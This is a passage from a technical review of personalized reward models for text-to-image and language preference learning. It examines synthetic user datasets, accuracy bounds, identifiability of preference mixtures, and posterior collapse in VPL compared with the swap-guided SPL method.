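The label is always the real user's choice. The colours create the conflict, because a blue image is preferred to an untinted one in the cool group and rejected in the warm group. If the groups contribute equally, a single-reward model cannot use the tint to predict which image won, but a model given the user's group can get every altered pair right from the tint alone. Chen and colleagues sometimes tinted the rejected image so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the tinted one.

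Chen and colleagues trained PAL on 116,031 pairs from the 50 users with the most labels, and tested it on 3,693 other pairs from the same users. With every pair altered (β = 1), PAL predicted 95.2% of the choices. The single-reward baseline, which they describe on the project's web page as having one prototype, predicted 75.4%. They report that PAL also captured the two groups at other mixture ratios.

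PAL's advantage should shrink as β falls, because the unaltered pairs contain little disagreement. If both models kept their β = 1 accuracy on altered pairs at β = 0.5, and matched each other on the unaltered half, the gap would fall from about 20 percentage points to 10. Comparing two methods on Pick-a-Filter therefore requires using the same β for both.

The baseline scored well above 50% because the tints did not change the winners, so it could still learn which images people generally prefer. But its 75.4% is also higher than the 71% or 72% that the best models reached on the original Pick-a-Pic test set. The 50 most active users may be easier to predict, or the prompts may have revealed which group a user was in. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, so a model might recognise a user's favourite subjects and learn which tint goes with them. The test set is also slightly unbalanced,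 with 57% of the pairs from the warm group.

PAL learned about more than colour. On the unaltered pairs, it still did better than CLIP-H/14, a general model for matching images with text, which scored about 65%.

The colour task itself is easy, however. A tint covers the whole image, and a short program could detect it by averaging the colours of the pixels. The model has to learn one fact about each user from hundreds or thousands of labels. The invented preference also never depends on the prompt, as in *Pets*.

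β controls how often colour matters and is a poor measure of how much it matters, although Chen and colleagues suggest reading it as the extent to which the groups prefer their colours. The real choice and the invented colour preference always agree, so no user has to choose between a better image in the wrong colour and a worse one in the right colour. A model could therefore score 100% on the altered pairs without learning how users make that trade-off.

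### Profiles with dozens of likes and dislikes

*ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei et al., 2024) gave its synthetic users much more detailed tastes. Several language models listed about 500 visual attributes in 20 categories, such as texture and colour palette. The researchers then created 5,000 users, which they call agents, and gave each one about 50 random attributes to like or dislike.

They required any two agents' profiles to have a Jaccard distance of at least 85%, where

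Jaccard distance = 1 − (number of attributes in both profiles) / (number of attributes in either profile).

Under this rule, two agents with 50 attributes each can share at most 13. Two random profiles of that size would share only about five, so the rule mostly removes rare near-duplicates. If half of each profile is dislikes, the agents will disagree on only two or three of those five. ViPer's agents therefore differ mainly in which attributes they care about. Two of them may have no conflict over a particular pair of images, whereas the groups in Pick-a-Filter disagree about every tint.

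Each agent got about ten images, generated from prompts that included some of the attributes it liked or disliked. GPT-4 then commented on the images as the agent, sometimes with typos or sarcasm. Salehi and colleagues used these comments to train a model to list a user's likes and dislikes from what the user has written.

ViPer argues that comments give a model more information than choices do. Someone who loves cool colours but hates pixel art cannot express both opinions by liking or disliking a piece of pixel art in cool colours. But a comment that praises the gloomy lighting states the preference directly, so extracting it is closer to reading comprehension than to learning from choices. ViPer's second model is a better test of preference learning because it is given only images that a user liked or disliked, and predicts whether the same user will like another one. It is trained on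 data from both the simulated agents and real Pick-a-Pic users.

*PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to create 50,153 agents and 990,998 images, about 20 per agent. A program added attributes from an agent's profile to a human-written prompt, and an image generator produced the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then played the agent and labelled each image as liked or disliked.

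Under the instructions, Claude had to rely strictly on the profile. An image counted as liked if it matched the liked attributes, and as disliked if it matched the disliked attributes or departed from the agent's taste. But an image can have a palette the agent likes and a style it dislikes. The instructions had no rule for which should count for more, so Claude had to decide, and it may have decided in the same way for all the agents.

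To prevent leakage, Mo and colleagues split the data by agent, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so every test agent is a new user. However, the test profiles come from the same list of attributes as the training profiles. A model has to handle new combinations of likes and dislikes, but each attribute has probably appeared many times in training. ViPer's main test used real people, who could not have been among the agents.

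Mo and colleagues first trained a model called PrefDisc to predict whether an agent would like an image, given images the agent had already labelled. They then used PrefDisc's internal representation of the user to guide an image generator, PrefGen. The representation carries some information about who the user is. A simple classifier could tell which of 300 agents it came from only 6% or 7% of the time, but that is about 20 times as often as chance.

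PrefDisc was also one of the judges of the finished images. On 136 test agents, it gave PrefGen 81.9 and the best rival 81.7. On real users from Pick-a-Pic, the scores were 76.8 and 69.4. These comparisons favour PrefGen because PrefDisc also guided its images. In a more independent test, 15 people with visual design experience looked at a user's history and chose between images from two generators. They preferred PrefGen's images in more than 63% of comparisons against every rival. However, they were inferring the users' tastes without asking them.

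Mo and colleagues also heavily cleaned the real users' data. They removed images that scored poorly on PickScore, a single-reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, and then discarded about 10% of the remaining samples because the preferences seemed unclear or inconsistent. Some of what they removed was surely noise. But a person with unusual taste will often like images that PickScore rates poorly, so the cleaning may also have removed some of the disagreement that a personalized model is supposed to learn.

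### Types of user learned from real choices

A builder can learn tastes from people's choices instead of inventing them. Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) did this in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* to train PASTA, an assistant that refines an image over several rounds. About 100 paid raters completed more than 7,000 sessions of five rounds each. In each round, the assistant expanded the rater's prompt in four ways and showed a column of four images for each version. The rater then chose the best column.

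The researchers combined these choices with public preference data and fitted a model with several types of user. They used expectation–maximization, a standard method for finding hidden groups. It alternates between estimating which type best explains each set of choices and adjusting the types to fit the choices assigned to them. The researchers therefore don't have to specify each type's tastes in advance, such as liking warm colours or disliking surrealism.

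To simulate a session, a program samples a type of user and a starting prompt. The assistant proposes four expansions of the prompt, the user model picks a column of images, and a second part of the model scores how satisfied the user is. Nabati and colleagues produced more than 30,000 sessions this way, with over 2.5 million images.

The assistant has to infer the simulated user's type from the choices made during the session. The starting prompt could also provide a clue, because the program draws the type and the prompt together, and some types may favour certain subjects. Real users' prompts can reveal something about them too, so removing this clue would make the simulation less realistic.

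Unlike ViPer's random profiles, these types disagree only as much as the fitted model found in real data. But any taste the model did not capture will be missing from every simulated session. The simulated users also choose purely by preference, while Nabati and colleagues acknowledge that real choices can depend on an image's position on the screen or on what the person saw earlier. The raters were also told to choose the column that best matched their original idea, so someone who picked a sleeping cat may have wanted one that day without preferring calm images in general.

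In the final test, human raters rather than simulated users compared PASTA with a baseline assistant, and PASTA did significantly better.

### Known weights and real choices

In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a way of modelling users on both synthetic and real preferences. Their method, PAT, describes each user by personal weights on scores that are the same for everyone, as Barreto and colleagues' RFM does.

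In the synthetic test, five simulated users judged images from Pick-a-Pic by five existing scores: how well the image matches the prompt, its aesthetic appeal, its colourfulness, and two models of general human preference, HPS and PickScore. Each user always chose the image with the higher weighted total of these scores. PAT learned from 100 pairs per user and correctly predicted 89% to 91% of the choices on another 100 pairs. The best single score for each user predicted 77% to 82%.

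Bai and colleagues knew the true weights, so they could also check whether PAT had found them. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. The table shows three of the users, with each true weight followed by the one PAT learned. The last row, calculated from the true weights, gives the similarity a guess of equal weights would have achieved.

| Score | User who cares mostly about colourfulness and HPS | User who cares most about matching the prompt | Balanced user |
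|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the prompt | 0.06 → 0.00 | 0.38 → 0.34 | 0.24 → 0.17 |
| Aesthetic appeal | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.06 → 0.00 | 0.11 → 0.00 |
| Colourfulness | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.18 → 0.12 |
| HPS | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.26 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.27 |
| PickScore | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.20 → 0.37 | 0.22 → 0.44 |
| Similarity of learned weights | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Similarity of equal weights | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

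PAT estimated the first user's weights very well. For the balanced user, it gave PickScore twice its true weight and gave aesthetic appeal none. A guess of equal weights would have been closer for this user and for the two users not shown, whose true weights were equal or almost equal. PAT's similarity was 0.87 for each of those two.

PAT could still predict the balanced user's choices because the scores overlap. HPS, PickScore and the prompt-matching score all build on the same kind of image–text model, so extra weight on one can make up for missing weight on another. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model has identified why a user prefers an image. Wrong weights could matter more when a generator uses them, because it may produce images that score highly on PickScore but poorly on something the user values.

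For real users, Bai and colleagues needed scores that covered more kinds of taste. They had a vision-language model mark which of ViPer's attributes appeared in each of 50,000 images, compressed these marks into 50 dimensions, and trained a model to score images on those dimensions. They took the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most pairs and held back 50 pairs from each for testing.

| Weights | Scoring model | Accuracy on held-back pairs |
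|---|---|---|
| Personal | Updated along with the weights | 77.1% |
| Personal | Fixed | 74.7% |
| Same for everyone | Updated along with the weights | 69.5% |
| Same for everyone | Fixed | 65.9% |

Personal weights improved accuracy by seven to nine points, whether or not the scoring model was fixed. Accuracy was still much lower than on the synthetic users. PAT had the exact five scores that those users followed, and the users never made a mistake, so its errors came from estimating the weights from only 100 pairs. With real people, the 23% error rate also reflects any tastes that the 50 dimensions leave out and any inconsistent choices.

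The synthetic experiment also tests only the last part of the method. PAT can learn useful weights when someone supplies the right scores, but finding those scores is the harder problem with real users. PAT's lead of 9 to 13 points on synthetic users is not directly comparable with its lead on real users, because the synthetic baseline could use a different score for each user, while the baseline for real users applied the same weights to everyone.

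Personal weights help a lot even though the dataset's users agreed on 94% of the pairs they had in common. Those shared pairs may not be typical. Users may also ask for different things. If one person mostly requests portraits and another mostly landscapes, each person's weights can capture what makes a good image of their usual subject, even if the two would agree on every pair. Bai and colleagues also describe holding back pairs rather than whole prompts, so if a user compared several images for the same prompt, some of those comparisons could be in the training data and others in the test data. Asking users to label one another's pairs would show how much of the improvement comes from differences in taste.

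PAT's weights also helped to generate images. GPT-5.5 wrote a profile of each user from ten of their pairs, then judged which of two new images fit the profile better. It chose PAT's image over an unpersonalized one 63.0% of the time. Four general measures of quality and prompt matching showed no consistent advantage for PAT, so its images probably weren't chosen just because they looked better. But the 631 users never saw the images, so the result depends on how well GPT-5.5 inferred their tastes.

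### How individual are real tastes?

Salehi and colleagues showed personalized images to the people they were meant for. Twenty participants each commented on 8 to 20 images, and ViPer used the comments to personalize new ones. Participants then ranked eight images for each of about 15 prompts, with only one of the eight personalized for them. When the other seven had no personalization, participants ranked their own image first 86.1% of the time. When the other seven were personalized for other participants, this fell to 65.4%. Random guessing would give 12.5% in both cases.

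If the participants belonged to two equal colour groups and the eight images differed only in tint, each person would find three or four other images as good as their own, and would rank their own first only about 25% of the time. The actual rate was 65.4%, so real tastes are much more individual than that. Still, in about a third of the rankings, people preferred an image made for somebody else. Salehi and colleagues attribute this partly to participants with similar tastes, and partly to details that people liked but had not mentioned in their comments.

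## What does an accuracy score on synthetic users measure?

Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which a reward model scores the user's preferred output higher. A personalized reward model with 75% accuracy may have learned a lot about its users or nothing, depending on how often the users in the test set disagree.

### The best score without knowing the user

Suppose a test set has two preference groups whose members never make mistakes. The groups conflict on a share c of the test pairs, and the larger group supplies a share m of the labels. A model that ignores the user can get every agreed pair right. On a conflicting pair it has to give everyone the same answer, so the best it can do is side with the larger group. Its highest possible accuracy is therefore

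(1 − c) + c·m = 1 − c(1 − m).

If the builder keeps only conflicting pairs and makes the groups equal in size, then c = 1 and m = 0.5, so the bound is 50%. In the full version of *Pets*, the two groups disagree about only one of the six comparisons, dogs against cats. If all six comparisons are equally common and the groups are equal in size, the bound is 1 − 1/12, or about 92%.

The table compares these bounds with the accuracies that Poddar and colleagues published in 2024, in percent.

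| Model or bound | Only dogs against cats | All six comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Single-reward model | 63.3 | 94.9 |
| DPL | 70.6 | 95.0 |
| VPL | 100 | 100 |
| Bound with equal groups | 50 | 91.7 |
| Bound with groups of 70% and 30% | 70 | 95 |

Neither the single-reward model nor DPL has information about the user, yet both exceed the bound for equal groups. Poddar and colleagues explain that their datasets are imbalanced, so a baseline can do better than guessing by fitting the majority. A split of about 70:30 would account for both columns. Both baselines would be at the bound for that split on the full version, while on dogs against cats, DPL would be at the bound and the single-reward model seven points below it.

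VPL leads the single-reward model by 37 points in one column and 5 in the other, although it has to learn the same thing about each user in both. The size of a lead therefore depends heavily on c.

The formula assumes that nothing in a pair reveals the user's group. If the honesty group asked mostly about medicine and the helpfulness group mostly about travel, a model could guess the group from the prompt and exceed the bound without any context pairs. *Pets* has a single prompt and randomly drawn sentences, so imbalance is the more likely explanation for a score above the bound on that dataset.

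With more than two groups, the bound is the share of labels that favor the more popular answer in each pair, averaged over all test labels. For UF-P-4, the version of UltraFeedback-P with four users who each judge by one attribute, the bound depends on how the users split.

| Users with a label for the pair | Split | Best accuracy without knowing the user |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 3–1 | 75% |
| Four | 2–2 | 50% |
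| Three, because one has a tie | 2–1 | 67% |
| Two, because two have ties | 1–1 | 50% |

Any undisputed pairs that survive the filters because of a tie have a bound of 100%. So the overall bound for UF-P-4 is above 50%, even though the builders removed every pair on which all four users agree. If half the pairs split 3–1 and half split 2–2, the overall bound is 62.5%.

In the 2024 results on UF-P-4, VPL scored 61.5% and the trained baseline, a single-reward model, scored 53.5%. But a perfect model that ignored the user might have done as well as VPL. Only a score above that perfect model's accuracy proves that a method used information about the user. A method that scores below this bound could also have beaten the baseline by judging the responses better. That is less likely when the method and the baseline share a design and training data, so the baseline is still worth reporting.

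A method can also score low for reasons unrelated to telling users apart. Poddar and colleagues trained a single-reward model and VPL on labels from only one user in UF-P-4, the honesty user. The single-reward model reached 77.0% accuracy and VPL 77.2%, so both misjudged nearly a quarter of the pairs even though there were no differences between users to learn.

The two problems are easier to tell apart when researchers report accuracy on agreed and conflicting pairs separately, as Choi and colleagues did for the two-group dataset in which every user gives eight labels. The groups conflict on about 52% of its test pairs, so the bound is about 74%. No method came near it, and even an oracle with a separate reward model for each true group scored 64.5%, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the small language model underneath. The overall scores therefore don't show that any method personalized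 its predictions. When the scores are split by pair type, the single-reward model was right on 74.5% of the agreed pairs and 49.9% of the conflicting ones, while CoPL roughly matched the oracle on the conflicting pairs.

### How much must a method learn about the user?

If a dataset has two groups and only conflicting pairs, a method has to learn one bit about each user, which a single noise-free context pair supplies. Four equally common groups require two bits, and therefore at least two context pairs. A perfect score on such a dataset can require far less information about each user than a method would need about a real person.

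Noise makes the task harder. Suppose a user gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, independently for each pair. A method could count how many context answers fit each group and pick the group with the most, choosing at random if there is a tie.

| Context pairs | Chance of finding the right group |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 16 | 98% |

The second answer doesn't help because it either confirms the first or produces a tie. With eight answers, the vote is right about 93% of the time, so a method that judged every response perfectly would still reach only about 93% accuracy on that user's noise-free choices.

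The table is consistent with Poddar and colleagues' test with flipped context answers. VPL stayed ahead of the single-reward model when a quarter of the answers were flipped, and it did better with longer contexts. When half were flipped, it fell to the single-reward model's level. This last result is a useful control because the context pairs still contained the same prompts and responses, and only the information in the answers was gone. VPL's advantage must therefore have come from the answers.

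However, the test covers only one kind of inconsistency. It flipped context answers at random, each with the same probability, and left the training labels and the choices to be predicted unchanged. People probably contradict themselves most often when two responses are close, and a person who misunderstands the task may make the same mistake every time, which a majority vote can't correct.

### A small pool of questions

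VPL draws its context pairs in UltraFeedback-P from a fixed pool of only 100 or 16 pairs, so the encoder receives the same pairs repeatedly. UF-P-2 has about 8,000 labelled examples, each with eight context pairs. With the pool of 16, the encoder would receive each pair about 4,000 times in one pass through the examples.

That makes memorization possible. Since the two users disagree on every pair, the pool has only two possible sets of answers, one the reverse of the other. An encoder could learn that preferring the first response in the seventh pair identifies the user who values helpfulness, without representing anything about helpfulness. It would then identify users perfectly from the pool and fail on any other pair. The reward model still has to judge new responses, so high accuracy shows that the reward model generalizes, but the encoder may not.

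Choi and colleagues criticize the design because every user must answer questions from the same small set, and they use a far larger set in their own version. A service could still realistically use a short fixed survey, and Poddar and colleagues name learning from ordinary conversation as future work. Researchers could measure how much the encoder has memorized by giving the trained model context pairs from outside the pool without retraining it.

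### New users and new tastes

A test on unseen users is often undemanding when the users are synthetic. Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 100 unseen users. With the smaller of their two language models, its accuracy was 63.8% on seen users and 63.9% on unseen users in the two-group dataset with eight labels per user, and 62.6% and 61.6% in the four-group dataset with 16 labels per user.

The small difference means that CoPL can use a few labels to place a new user among users with similar preferences. The unseen users belong to the same two or four groups as the seen ones, so the result isn't evidence that CoPL can model a new taste. Testing more users from these groups would only make the accuracy estimate more precise.

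To test whether a method works for users with new tastes, a builder has to keep a whole group of users out of training. Barreto and colleagues did this by leaving out one reward model at a time. A builder could do the same with UF-P-4 by training on three attributes and testing on the fourth, but the result would depend on which attribute was left out. If truthfulness ratings closely follow honesty ratings, a method could do well on the truthfulness user by treating it as another honesty user.

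### What comparisons can identify

Even with good training and unlimited data, no method can tell two populations apart if they would produce exactly the same labels. Statisticians call a population's parameters identifiable if no other values would give the same data. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, distinguishes two versions of this property for mixtures of groups. Strict identifiability requires the parameters to be unique for every possible population, apart from swapping the names of the groups. Generic identifiability allows exceptions of measure zero, which parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would almost surely avoid.

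In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider anonymous pairwise choices from two groups that each follow a Bradley–Terry model over the same items. They prove that, with at least five items, the exact share of choices favouring each item in each pair generically determines both groups' scores and sizes.

Four items are too few because they give fewer equations than unknowns. With n items, each of the two groups has n − 1 free scores, because only the gaps between scores matter, and the group sizes add one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. The data supply n(n − 1)/2 shares, each of which gives one equation. Four items therefore give six equations for seven unknowns, and five items give ten for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the problem as a system of polynomials,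 used computer algebra to check a particular example with five items, and proved that the result carries over to almost all other cases. The theorem covers only two groups and assumes unlimited data.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They describe a user by a list of weights β on the features of a response. Suppose half the population has the weights β and the other half has −β, so each half dislikes what the other likes, equally strongly. Their preferences cancel out, and the pooled labels split 50:50 on every pair of responses. The split would be the same if β were twice as large, or if nobody had any preference.

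The two results are compatible because generic identifiability allows rare exceptions, and one of them is two groups of exactly equal size with exactly opposite tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues also attempt a harder problem, recovering any distribution of tastes, while Zhang and colleagues assume there are two groups.

Real populations are unlikely to be so symmetrical, but dataset builders often make synthetic ones symmetrical on purpose. UF-P-2, for example, uses two equal groups that disagree on every pair. The groups can't be learned from their pooled labels, however many labels there are. A method that doesn't use user identity, such as DPL, therefore can't separate the groups in this dataset, and its failure to do so shouldn't count against it.

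Asking for a favourite among three options solves the problem. In this example, half the users score A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2.

| Population | Every pairwise comparison | Favourite is A | Favourite is B | Favourite is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves | 50:50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50:50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Few people choose B, which shows that the population is divided, even though each person answered only once and anonymously. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an economics theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012), which shows that one choice from each user among three or more options can identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that responses vary enough along every feature, that very extreme tastes are rare enough, and that users' tastes are independent of the options they see.

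Many pairwise choices from the same person can also determine that person's weights, by solving a set of linear equations, if the pairs differ in enough independent ways and the probability of each choice is known. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, and Chidambaram and colleagues expect it to be very large for realistic reward models. VPL works with a few context pairs on UltraFeedback-P only because it has already learned the dataset's few types of preferences and has to pick one of them.

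Chidambaram and colleagues tested the theory on users who choose the phrase that best fits their personality. Of these users, 30% have the first personality, 30% have the second, which is the exact opposite of the first, and 40% have the third. Each user chooses once, from either two or three phrases. The method under test, EM-DPO, finds the groups by expectation–maximization and trains a language model for each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

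| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained on the true groups | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

The single model's accuracy is close to chance for the first two personalities, because their choices cancel out in the pooled labels. It does better for the third, whose preferences are all that remain. Adding a third phrase to each choice raises EM-DPO's accuracy for the two opposed personalities by seven and three points, but EM-DPO still scores far below the models trained on the true groups. Some of that gain may occur simply because a choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two. Even the models trained on the true groups stay below 80%, partly because these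 users choose with Bradley–Terry noise and sometimes pick the phrase they like less.

Identifiability also affects whether a system should personalize at all. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three situations with matching pooled labels. The right response was to average the labels when they were noisy, to personalize when users had lasting disagreements, and to ask for more information when preferences were missing. With 512 anonymous labels per question, a decision rule did little better than chance at choosing among the three responses. It became reliable only when it had both repeated labels and an option to abstain.

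### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher. A model that scores the preferred response 0.1 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 10 higher, so accuracy can't show whether a model has learned how strongly a user prefers one response to the other.

A reward model can't learn how strong a preference is from noise-free synthetic users. A Bradley–Terry model estimates strength from how consistent a user's choices are, but a user who always picks the more honest response produces the same labels whether they care about honesty a little or a lot. Widening the gap between the two responses' rewards always lowers the loss on these labels, so the size of the final gap reflects when training stopped and how the developer regularized the model.

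Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match the frequency of the outcomes. Suppose two models have no information about the user, and the population is evenly divided between two responses. The first model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the second gives one of them a 99% chance. Both are right half the time if the first breaks its ties at random. Their average losses, measured by −log of the probability given to the actual choice, are 0.69 and 2.31. Only the first model's probabilities would show a developer that the model should ask the user a question before acting.

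This omission especially affects DPL, which is designed to flag outputs on which people's preferences conflict. It may correctly flag a pair even when it has no way to predict which output an individual will choose. An accuracy table would mark its prediction for that pair wrong half the time.

Some studies also report the reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred response's score exceeds the other's. In a second experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion polls from four countries to simulate users. For the Indonesian users, EM-DPO had a larger margin than a single DPO model (1.47 against 1.14) but a lower accuracy (71.5% against 73.2%). EM-DPO's margins were also larger than those of models trained on the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues interpret this as a sign that EM-DPO found further structure within the countries. Overconfident scores would also produce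 larger margins, and a calibration test could help tell which explanation is right.

Most reward models are built to train a policy, such as a chatbot or a robot controller, and two reward models with identical accuracy can train very different policies. For example, Poddar and colleagues rescaled VPL's rewards in the maze. For any one user, the new reward rises whenever the old one does, so it ranks every pair the same way and has the same accuracy, but it trained a better policy.

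Perfect prediction of the pooled choices wouldn't guarantee a good policy for the population either. Shirali and colleagues prove that standard RLHF and DPO can't, in general, find the policy that gives users the highest average reward when their preferences differ. If they could, a developer could calculate each response's average reward from the resulting policy, but anonymous comparisons don't contain that information.

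## Why do studies report different results on the same dataset?

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues reported that VPL predicted about 75% of choices on UF-P-2, 25 percentage points more than a single-reward model. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports almost no advantage for VPL on a dataset of the same name. The table gives the accuracies from both papers in percent, along with the base model, which is the language model that each reward model started from. SPL (swap-guided preference learning) is Kim and Kim's method.

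| Version | Year and base model | Single-reward model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 2024, GPT-2 | 49.84 | 74.75 | – |
| UF-P-2 | 2024, Llama 2 7B (one run) | 47.17 | 76.41 | – |
| UF-P-2 | 2026, Llama 3.2 3B | 62.25 | 62.37 | 63.28 |
| UF-P-2 | 2026, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.59 | 62.66 | 63.71 |
| UF-P-4 | 2024, GPT-2 | 53.48 | 61.49 | – |
| UF-P-4 | 2026, Llama 3.2 3B | 57.07 | 57.03 | 61.56 |
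| UF-P-4 | 2026, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.40 | 57.14 | 62.21 |

Judged only by the best scores, SPL is slightly ahead of VPL on UF-P-4 and almost 13 points behind on UF-P-2. But the single-reward model's score on UF-P-2 also rose by 12 points between the two studies. A fault in VPL cannot explain that rise, because the single-reward model has no user variable.

### How VPL can stop using its user variable

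Write z for the user vector that VPL draws from its encoder's distribution. For each user, training maximizes

average log-probability of the user's choices given z − β × (distance between the encoder's distribution and the prior).

The prior is a fixed reference distribution, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) for one dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The penalty discourages overfitting, and β sets its weight.

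Suppose the encoder gives the helpfulness user a mean of 2 and the honesty user a mean of −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each user's distance from the prior is then about 2.3. If the encoder gave both users the prior, the distance would be zero, but z would contain no information about which user is choosing.

If the reward model doesn't use z, the encoder can't improve the predictions. It can only reduce the penalty, which it does by giving every user the prior. This is called posterior collapse, and it makes VPL work like a single-reward model.

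Collapse is a familiar problem in variational autoencoders, the kind of model that inspired VPL. Kim and Kim believe they are the first to report it in preference learning, and they suggest two causes. The encoder has to compress long, ambiguous texts, so its vectors may be unreliable and the reward model may learn to predict without them. The reward model may also be able to predict most choices from the prompt and responses alone.

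The second cause depends on the dataset. If two equally common users disagree on every pair, a reward model that uses only the text gets 50% accuracy and can improve only by using z. If the users agree on many pairs, the model can improve a lot using the text alone and may never learn to use z.

### Testing for collapse

In a swap test on *Pets*, Kim and Kim reversed every label in a user's context pairs to create a user with the opposite preferences, then compared the encoder's output for the two users. With Llama 3.2 3B, the mean changed sign when the labels were reversed, while the variance stayed about the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, the mean and variance both stayed the same, so the encoder had stopped responding to the user's answers.

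They also counted active dimensions, those in which the encoder's mean has a variance above 0.005 across the test set. The table shows the percentage of VPL's 1,024 dimensions that were active on UF-P-2, with VPL's accuracy in brackets.

| β | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% (62.04) | 0% (62.46) |
| 0.000003 | 88% (62.37) | 91% (62.66) |
| 0.00003 | 14% (62.29) | 91% (62.54) |

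Accuracy stayed within about 0.2 points of the single-reward model's whether or not the dimensions were active. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active dimensions at any of these settings.

So VPL can fail without a full collapse. An active dimension shows that the encoder's output varies between examples, but the variation may have nothing to do with the user's preferences. It could reflect which questions were in the context, for instance. The swap test can detect this, because reversing the labels changes the answers but not the questions.

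Neither test shows whether the reward model uses the vector z. To check this, Kim and Kim replaced z with a random draw from the prior and measured how much worse the predictions became. The difference was negligible for VPL but remained clear for SPL.

### Training with an opposite user

SPL builds the swap test into training. The encoder processes each user's context pairs twice, once with the real labels and once with the labels reversed. An extra loss term pushes the two means in opposite directions and keeps the variances alike:

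½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)).

Here μ and ℓ are the means and log-variances for the real user, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the opposite user, and cos is cosine similarity. Kim and Kim set η to 0.1, so the means count for more.

SPL also transforms the encoder's bell curve into a more flexible distribution. It uses the part of the encoder's output that reverses when the labels are reversed to shift the user's vector, and the part that stays the same to scale it. SPL then uses the vector to rescale and shift the representation of the response, whereas VPL attaches the vector to that representation.

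In the original UF-P-2, the opposite of the helpfulness user is the honesty user, because the two disagree on every pair. If the dataset also includes pairs on which all users agree, the opposite user prefers the response in those pairs that none of them prefer. This opposite user is still useful for training the encoder, but doesn't represent anyone in the population.

The transformation alone reached 59.1% on UF-P-4 with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding either the extra loss or the new way of using the vector raised the score to 62.1%, and the full method reached 62.2%. The extra loss mattered more with the smaller Llama model. Without that loss, SPL scored 58.5%, three points below the full method, although 79% of its dimensions were active.

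The number of context pairs also affects accuracy. When Kim and Kim gave the smaller model only two to four pairs per user instead of up to eight, SPL's accuracy on UF-P-4 fell to 58.1%, just over a point above the single-reward model's. SPL was less affected by errors, scoring 61.4% with a quarter of the labels flipped.

SPL's lead over the single-reward model is clear on UF-P-4 but much less certain on UF-P-2, where it is only about one point. The scores vary by 0.1 or 0.2 points between training runs, but that range does not include sampling error from the choice of test examples. With 6,042 test examples, sampling error adds a standard error of about 0.6 points to each accuracy.

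### Did both studies use the same data?

The published settings differ in several ways.

| Setting | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| β on UltraFeedback-P | 0 | 0.0000003 to 0.00003 |
| UF-P-2 data per type of user | About 4,000 pairs | 27,818 training and 3,021 test examples |
| UF-P-4 data per type of user | About 7,500 pairs | 27,818 training and 3,021 test examples |
| Pool from which context pairs come | 100 pairs for GPT-2, 16 for Llama 2 | 16 pairs |

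The 2026 counts per type are correct only if the examples are evenly divided among the types. Poddar and colleagues made four or eight copies of each training example and gave each copy a different context, and similar copying could explain some of the larger numbers. Copying would not explain why UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 have identical counts per type in 2026, even though the original filters left almost twice as many pairs per user in UF-P-4. Kim and Kim may have used the same pairs for both versions.

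The single-reward scores are stronger evidence. In the original UF-P-2, the two users disagree on every pair, so a single-reward model, which ignores the user, can score at most 50%, however good its base model is. The single-reward model could reach 62.25% only if the users agreed on about a quarter or more of the test pairs.

Choi and colleagues built their own versions from UF-P-4 pairs to test CoPL. Their baseline, a single-reward model, scored 61.8% with two groups and 56.2% with four, close to Kim and Kim's 62.3% and 57.1%. In the two-group version, the users agree on about half of the test pairs. Kim and Kim's UF-P-2 may have a similar mix.

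Results also differ between models that don't personalize. The single-reward model that Poddar and colleagues trained only on UF-P-4's honesty user reached 77.0%, whereas the separate models that Choi and colleagues trained for each of the four users averaged 61.5%. No model in either test had to infer which user was choosing, so that task can't explain the 15.5-point gap. The honesty user may be easier to predict than the others, and the pairs in the 2024 data may also be easier.

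The 2024 and 2026 versions of UF-P-2 are therefore almost certainly different, but how they came to differ is not established. Poddar, Wan and colleagues released their datasets, trained models and *vpl llm*, the code for their text experiments. Kim and Kim have also released code and data. Comparing the two sets of files could settle the question.

### Could β or the base model explain the rest?

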